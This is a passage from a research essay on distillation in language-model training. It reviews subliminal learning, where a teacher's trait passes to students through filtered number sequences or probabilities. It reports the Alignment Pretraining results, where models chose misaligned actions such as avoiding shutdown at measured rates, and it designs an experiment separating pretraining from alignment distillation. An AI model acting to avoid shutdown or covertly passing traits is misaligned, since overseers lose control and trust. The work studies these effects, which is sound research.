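This can be positive or negative. If pruning barely changed the outputs, $r$ would be small, $K\Delta_k$ would be close to $J\Delta$, and the guarantee would nearly hold. But NVIDIA's pruned models needed around 100 billion tokens of retraining to recover, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

#### What happens when the models differ

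In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to share. They fine-tuned small base models to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. They trained control students on numbers written by models without the preference.

The table shows the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. The rise is the median percentage-point increase in the animal's probability among those students only. "Data" means the order of the training text for the Pythia models and the choice of text for the OLMo models.

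| Teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: rise | OLMo: share | OLMo: rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row has more successes than chance would produce, so subliminal learning doesn't require shared starting weights. It is far stronger when the two models are identical before fine-tuning. Sharing only the starting weights kept some of that advantage in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo.

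The preference also passed in both directions between Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. However, Pythia's developers trained those models separately, whereas a pruned student starts with weights taken from its parent. A pruned student may therefore respond to its parent's traits more strongly than an unrelated small model would, but the experiment did not test this inference.

If this is right, it matters most for SFT on responses from a teacher that descends from the same parent model as the student. Llama 3.2 would be the most likely case if Meta used responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because both models come from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B is a less likely case because at least its earlier version learned from responses by Mixtral and Nemotron models, which don't share its Llama parent.

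#### Copying probabilities instead of words

Pretraining distillation uses the teacher's probabilities, and shared weights seem to matter much less when the student learns from those. Tang and colleagues also ran on-policy distillation on ordinary text, after removing passages that mentioned the animal. The preference still passed to students that differed from the teacher in starting weights, data order and training text, and students built from the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. In a wider test with larger models, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

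Part of the explanation is that the teacher can give "bear" a slightly higher probability as the next word even when the text never mentions bears, and the student copies that. Restricting the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removing the names of animals sharply reduced transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

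An instruct teacher could pass on its tendency to answer questions by giving answers a higher probability wherever one might plausibly come next. This would affect Gemma 2 as much as the pruned models. Inherited weights could add to the effect but wouldn't be necessary.

These experiments differ greatly from the training of Gemma 2 or Llama 3.2. A favourite animal is a much narrower trait than an assistant's overall behaviour, and most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters. For Pythia, transfer through numbers between different models was often strongest after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

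Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If LoRA were the only cause, the effect would have little bearing on pretraining, which changes every weight. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect in a Pythia model when they trained all the weights.

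### Differences that survive identical post-training

Even without a teacher's probabilities, pretraining can affect how aligned a model is after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data about AI. Each received 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

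The researchers then gave the models scenarios in which an AI system had to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column of results but not like those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
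|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and the same DPO, on 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 points before post-training to 25 after, though the prompts also differed.

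The same post-training can therefore produce quite different levels of alignment, depending on the base model. A method that seems excellent on one base model may owe part of its success to what that model had already learned. Before post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved worse than the one trained on ordinary text, but afterward it behaved better.

Other language models, including several instruct models, wrote the synthetic documents, so the students learned from text written by post-trained models during pretraining. But the same set of models wrote both the aligned and the misaligned documents, so the difference between those two students must come mainly from what the documents described, not from their shared writing style.

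Tice and colleagues also found that the extra alignment documents lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 points. If the base model already has such a loss, the difference between the base and instruct scores won't include it, as in the invented recall example.

This experiment measured choices between two written options, and its error bars cover eight versions of the prompt, not repeated training runs. It is good evidence that pretraining and post-training interact, but it didn't involve logit distillation, so it can't show how much alignment an instruct teacher's probabilities would carry.

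### Testing a base model for alignment

Developers rarely describe the pretraining teacher fully, so readers may have to look for its influence in the base model. Readers can run several checks with public weights.

One test is to give the base model plain instructions without a chat template, the set of markers that shows an instruct model where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The instructions are ones a program can check, such as "Describe a river in exactly three sentences." The test leaves out worked examples because a base model can imitate those without any alignment. A high score shows that the model learned to follow instructions before post-training, but the cause could be instruction data in its mid-training text.

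**Refusal rate** can be measured by giving the model harmful and harmless requests as plain text and counting explicit refusals separately from irrelevant or incoherent continuations. Measuring the probability of a typical opening such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" can also reveal a tendency to refuse that is too weak to show up in a few samples. Recent web pages contain chatbot refusals, so a base model of similar age trained without a teacher is a better comparison than an older one.

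The scenario questions from *Alignment Pretraining* work on base models because each offers two fixed answers. The paper varied the wording and reversed the order of the answers, which guards against a model that simply prefers option A. A low rate of misaligned choices doesn't prove that there was an instruct teacher, since filtering text about AI out of the training data was enough to lower the rate from 45% to 31%.

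**Closeness to the teacher's instruct version.** This check is more specific to distillation. Run the student and both versions of its suspected teacher on the same $N$ tokens of ordinary text, and calculate

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(t^{\text{instruct}}_n\,\|\,s_n\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(t^{\text{base}}_n\,\|\,s_n\big)\Big]$$

where $s_n$ is the student's distribution at position $n$ and $t_n$ is the teacher's. A negative value means that the student is closer to the instruct version. In the quiz example, suppose the student gives another question a probability of 0.3, the answer 0.6 and anything else 0.1. Its divergence is 0.15 from the instruct teacher and 0.21 from the base teacher, so that position contributes −0.06.

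The calculation requires a shared vocabulary and public weights for both versions of the teacher. Gemma 2 27B and the two Llama 3.1 teachers meet those conditions. Questions and requests should have their own average, because the two versions may be almost indistinguishable on other text.

A positive value doesn't rule out an instruct teacher. Post-training often makes a model's predictions more certain, and a small student tends to be less certain than either version of the teacher, which could place it closer to the base version whatever it learned from. The OLMo-2 students would be good for measuring this bias. They were all mid-trained on the same text, so any difference in $S$ between the next-token student and the distilled ones should come from the distillation.

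## Designing an experiment that separates the two

A researcher could measure the effect of alignment distillation on an existing small base model with about 450 GPU hours. Testing whether pretraining distillation explains the small capability loss instead would require training new base models, which takes about 30 times as much compute.

### The inexpensive version

Start from a released base model that learned from a teacher in pretraining, such as Llama 3.2 1B or Gemma 2 2B.

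1. Fine-tune it on a few thousand human-written conversations so that it can answer in a chat format. Every later run starts from this checkpoint.
2. Choose one set of prompts for both kinds of alignment, leaving out any that resemble the test questions.
3. For distilled alignment, have a larger instruct model write ten responses to each prompt. A reward model picks the best one, and the student trains on it.
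4. For direct alignment, have the student write the ten responses itself. The same reward model picks the best, and the student trains on it with the same loss. Work through the prompts in several rounds, so that the responses always come from a recent version of the student.
5. Save checkpoints often, and find a pair at which the two versions are equally well aligned.
6. Compare the scores of that pair on capability tests.

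The two versions are meant to differ only in who wrote the responses. The reward model should be one trained on human comparisons, because one trained on another model's judgments would make that model a teacher in the direct version.

The gap between the two final scores is the effect of alignment distillation, since the base score cancels out. But this result applies only to bases that were already distilled. Even if distilled alignment scored 3 points higher on those, it might not improve a base with ordinary pretraining at all.

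This design tests training on a teacher's written responses, the main source of Gemma 2's SFT data. On-policy distillation would need a third version.

### The full version

The full version needs a model family with public data and checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes one, OLMo 2, which was released with its training data, code and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

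1. **Choose the pretraining teacher.** It must never have been post-trained, so use the 7B OLMo-2 model from the first stage of pretraining. The later mid-training mix is unsuitable because about 17% of the version used for the 7B model is instruction data.
2. **Train two 1B bases** from the same random starting weights, on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One learns from the next token and the other from the teacher's probabilities.
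3. **Align each base both ways**, following the inexpensive version. This gives the four models of the two-by-two comparison.
4. **Repeat with new starting weights and a new data order.** The calculation below calls for five pairs of bases.

The finished first-stage teacher has seen roughly the whole dataset once, including any text the students would get. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, avoided this overlap by training teachers and students on different parts of their data. With OLMo-2, one can use a checkpoint from partway through training as the teacher and give the students text from later in that training. The earlier checkpoint may also be a better teacher. Lu and Liu distilled 1.7B students from an 8B teacher, and the students' benchmark scores improved most when the teacher had trained on only 30 billion tokens.

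The distilled base should learn from the teacher's probabilities alone, as Gemma 2's small models and Minitron did. Busbridge and colleagues found that this works about as well as the best mixture of distillation and next-token training, but Lu and Liu generally found it worse. A short trial run should therefore check that the distilled base performs better.

OLMo-2's own post-training can't serve as the direct version because its preference data contains responses from a pool of 20 models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

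### What to hold equal, leave out and add

Both base models need to train on the same number of tokens and finish the same learning-rate schedule. Springer and colleagues point out that the public checkpoints they compared had stopped at different points in the schedule, so the learning rate varied along with the amount of training.

Training both bases on the same number of tokens takes more compute for the distilled one, because the teacher also has to process the text. With equal compute, the next-token base could train on about 258 billion tokens, but that would test a different question, and longer training can itself make a model more fragile.

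Post-training should use the same prompts and the same number of response tokens for every combination, and try the same few learning rates on each. The learning rate should be chosen on a set of questions separate from those in the final evaluation. Walsh and colleagues did something similar with GSM8K, looking at only 200 of its 1,319 questions while they chose their training data.

Models can differ in alignment even after the same post-training. The students trained by He and colleagues, for example, scored from 61.6 to 69.5 on IFEval. It is therefore better to plot capability against alignment for all the saved checkpoints and compare models at the same level of alignment. IFEval and a judge's ratings of open-ended answers can measure alignment, but the training reward model shouldn't be used, because the student may have learned to exploit it.

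The experiment should leave out pruning and model averaging. Averaging three mid-training runs raised OLMo-2 7B's MMLU score by up to 1.2 points over the best single run, more than half the effect this experiment is meant to detect.

Two additions would be worth the effort:

- **An instruct teacher in pretraining.** This would connect the new results to those of He and colleagues. OLMo-2 7B Instruct also went through mid-training, so a base distilled from the mid-trained 7B model would help separate the two influences.
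- **Averaging after the fact.** Once the main comparison is finished, average the repeated runs of each recipe, or blend each aligned model with its base. This needs no further training.

### Tests that can show a loss

A 1B model scores close to chance on many multiple-choice tests. He and colleagues' starting checkpoint scored barely above chance on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (26.2 on each of the last two).

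The completion format works better. It compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer, rather than asking for a letter. In this format, a 1B model that Walsh and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens scored 35.2 on MMLU. The main score could combine this version of MMLU (14,042 questions) with two tests of free recall, TriviaQA (7,993) and Natural Questions (3,610), for a total of 25,645 questions.

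Mathematics needs a separate score because post-training often teaches it, and the gains could hide losses on the other tests.

Perplexity on held-out web text is a useful second measure. Springer and colleagues preferred it to accuracy for small models because it is smoother and less noisy. But it can rise simply because post-training has shifted the model's predictions toward conversation, so a rise alone doesn't prove forgetting.

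### How many questions and training runs

Suppose the experiment should detect a true 2-point difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions. When each question is simply right or wrong, it becomes approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $d$ is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If $d$ is 20%, a 2-point difference needs about 3,900 questions. A 2-point interaction needs about 7,800, because it compares two differences and has twice the variance.

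The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but DROP has many questions about each passage. Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error on DROP three times as large, so DROP is a poor choice for the main score.

Training runs are a bigger constraint than questions. If repeated alignment runs from one base vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and there are $r$ runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

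$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{r}+\frac{d}{n}}$$

For the interaction, multiply by $\sqrt2$. With all 25,645 questions and a correction for the small number of runs, the requirements are as follows.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs of each kind for a 2-point difference | Runs of each kind for a 2-point interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3 | 4 |
| 1 point | 6 | 13 |
| 2 points | 20 | 46 |

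The middle row is a guess and should be replaced with results from a few trial runs. At 1 point, the inexpensive version needs 12 aligned models, six of each kind.

The full version also has to account for random variation between pretraining runs. If the true effect of alignment distillation varies by 0.5 points between bases of the same kind, five pairs of bases would be just enough to detect a 2-point interaction, with each base aligned four times with distillation and four times without. That requires 10 bases and 80 aligned models. With the same models but only the two recall tests, the smallest detectable interaction would be about 2.3 points.

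All the models must answer the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that comparing the models question by question and averaging repeated answers lets controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

The error bars are also worth checking with a null test, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). This test splits the runs of one recipe into two groups and compares them as if they came from different recipes. If, over many such splits, much more than 5% of the comparisons show a "significant" difference, the error bars are too small.

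### Computing cost

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Running a model without training it takes about 2.

The estimates below use a student with 1.48 billion parameters, and a teacher and a reward model with 7 billion each. For alignment, they assume the 866,138 prompts in OLMo-2 1B's SFT data, 500 tokens per response and two passes through the chosen responses.

| Item | Operations |
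|---|---|
| One next-token base, 100 billion tokens | 8.9 × 10²⁰ |
| The teacher's forward passes on the same text | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| One distilled base, including the teacher | 2.3 × 10²¹ |
| Writing and scoring the teacher's responses, done once | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| One distilled alignment run | 0.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| One direct alignment run, including writing and scoring | 8.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| **Inexpensive version, 12 aligned models** | **6.5 × 10²⁰** |
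| **Full version, 10 bases and 80 aligned models** | **2.0 × 10²²** |

If a modern GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the full version takes about 13,600 GPU hours, or 18 days on 32 GPUs, the number He and colleagues used for most of their training. Writing responses uses GPUs less efficiently than training does, and trial runs add more time, so the real figure could easily be twice as high.

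The pretraining teacher accounts for over a third of the total. A 1B teacher would take about a fifth as much compute to run and might work just as well, given Lu and Liu's results with teachers the same size as the student.

Long post-training would greatly increase the experiment's compute budget. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 45 billion post-training tokens for the newer Olmo 3 family. Training 80 models on that many tokens would take twice as much compute as all the pretraining in this experiment.

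The main compromise is short pretraining. These bases would get about 68 tokens per parameter, while Gemma 2's small models got nearly 1,000. Matching that ratio would take about 1.5 trillion tokens per base and 165,000 GPU hours for pretraining alone.

Before training all ten bases, it makes sense to train one next-token base and align it directly. If alignment barely reduces its capabilities, neither kind of distillation has a loss to prevent. Starting both bases from OLMo-2 1B's checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens and varying only the last 60 billion would take less compute than longer pretraining, but it would resemble Minitron's short distillation more than Gemma 2's.

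### Reading the four outcomes

The capability costs in this table are invented. In every row, the model with neither kind of distillation loses 6 points and the model with both loses 2.

| What matters | Neither | Alignment distillation only | Pretraining distillation only | Both | Effect seen in the inexpensive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pretraining distillation | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
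| Only alignment distillation | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both, and they add up | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Each helps only with the other | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Only pretraining distillation matters if the distilled base models lose less capability than the others under both kinds of alignment, and changing the kind of alignment makes no difference for either type of base model. The popular explanation, that alignment distillation keeps the loss low, would then be wrong.

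**Only alignment distillation matters** if it reduces capability loss by a similar amount for both base models, and both lose the same amount when aligned the same way. This result would support the original claim.

**The effects are additive** if each kind of distillation reduces the capability loss and their interaction is close to zero. Each kind's share of the credit then doesn't depend on which is added first.

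**Each helps only when combined with the other** if the model with both loses clearly less capability than the other three, which all lose about the same. There is then no sensible way to divide the credit. The inexpensive version would show the same 4-point benefit as it would if alignment distillation worked on its own, which is the main reason to run the full version.

The opposite interaction is also possible. If either kind of distillation gives the full benefit alone, the capability loss would be 6 with neither kind and 2 in the other three conditions, and the inexpensive version of the experiment would show no effect.

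The experiment needs a criterion for "no difference" that is set in advance. One reasonable choice is to call an effect absent only if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 points. A nonsignificant result that doesn't meet this criterion is inconclusive.

The two base models will probably start with different scores, so the experiment should also report the final scores and the share of each base model's correct answers lost in post-training.

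### How the experiment could fail

The most likely problem is that the two versions will not be equally aligned. A 1B student's best responses may be much worse than the teacher's, so the direct version may never reach the distilled version's level of alignment. The two curves of capability against alignment would then barely overlap, or the version that keeps more capability would change with the alignment level chosen for the comparison. Comparing them at the highest level both can reach is fair, but it doesn't measure how much capability is lost with stronger alignment.

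If the base models score near chance on a test, the measured drop after post-training will be near zero for all of them, including the one with neither kind of distillation. For example, He et al.'s next-token student scored 51.4 on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50, both before and after post-training. The main score should exclude any test on which a base model scores less than about 10 points above guessing.

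If the teacher and student use different tokenizers, the same position in their probability lists can stand for different tokens. When the lists happen to be the same length, the program runs without an error but trains the student to predict the wrong tokens. The distillation loss then stays high, and the distilled base model does worse than the one trained on next-token prediction. Encoding the same text with both tokenizers and checking that every token ID matches can catch this before training. Training on written responses avoids the problem because the student's own tokenizer processes the text, but on-policy distillation is still affected.

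A distilled base model may also do no better than its partner because its teacher was unsuitable. In that case, a small capability loss would be weak evidence about Gemma 2, whose small models probably benefited from their teachers.

Finally, the two teachers may be too closely related. If OLMo-2 7B Instruct writes the alignment responses, they come from a descendant of the model that taught the distilled base in pretraining. The distilled base may imitate them more easily for that reason, which could look like the fourth outcome. Repeating some of the runs with responses from an unrelated model would show whether the benefit depends on the teachers being related.
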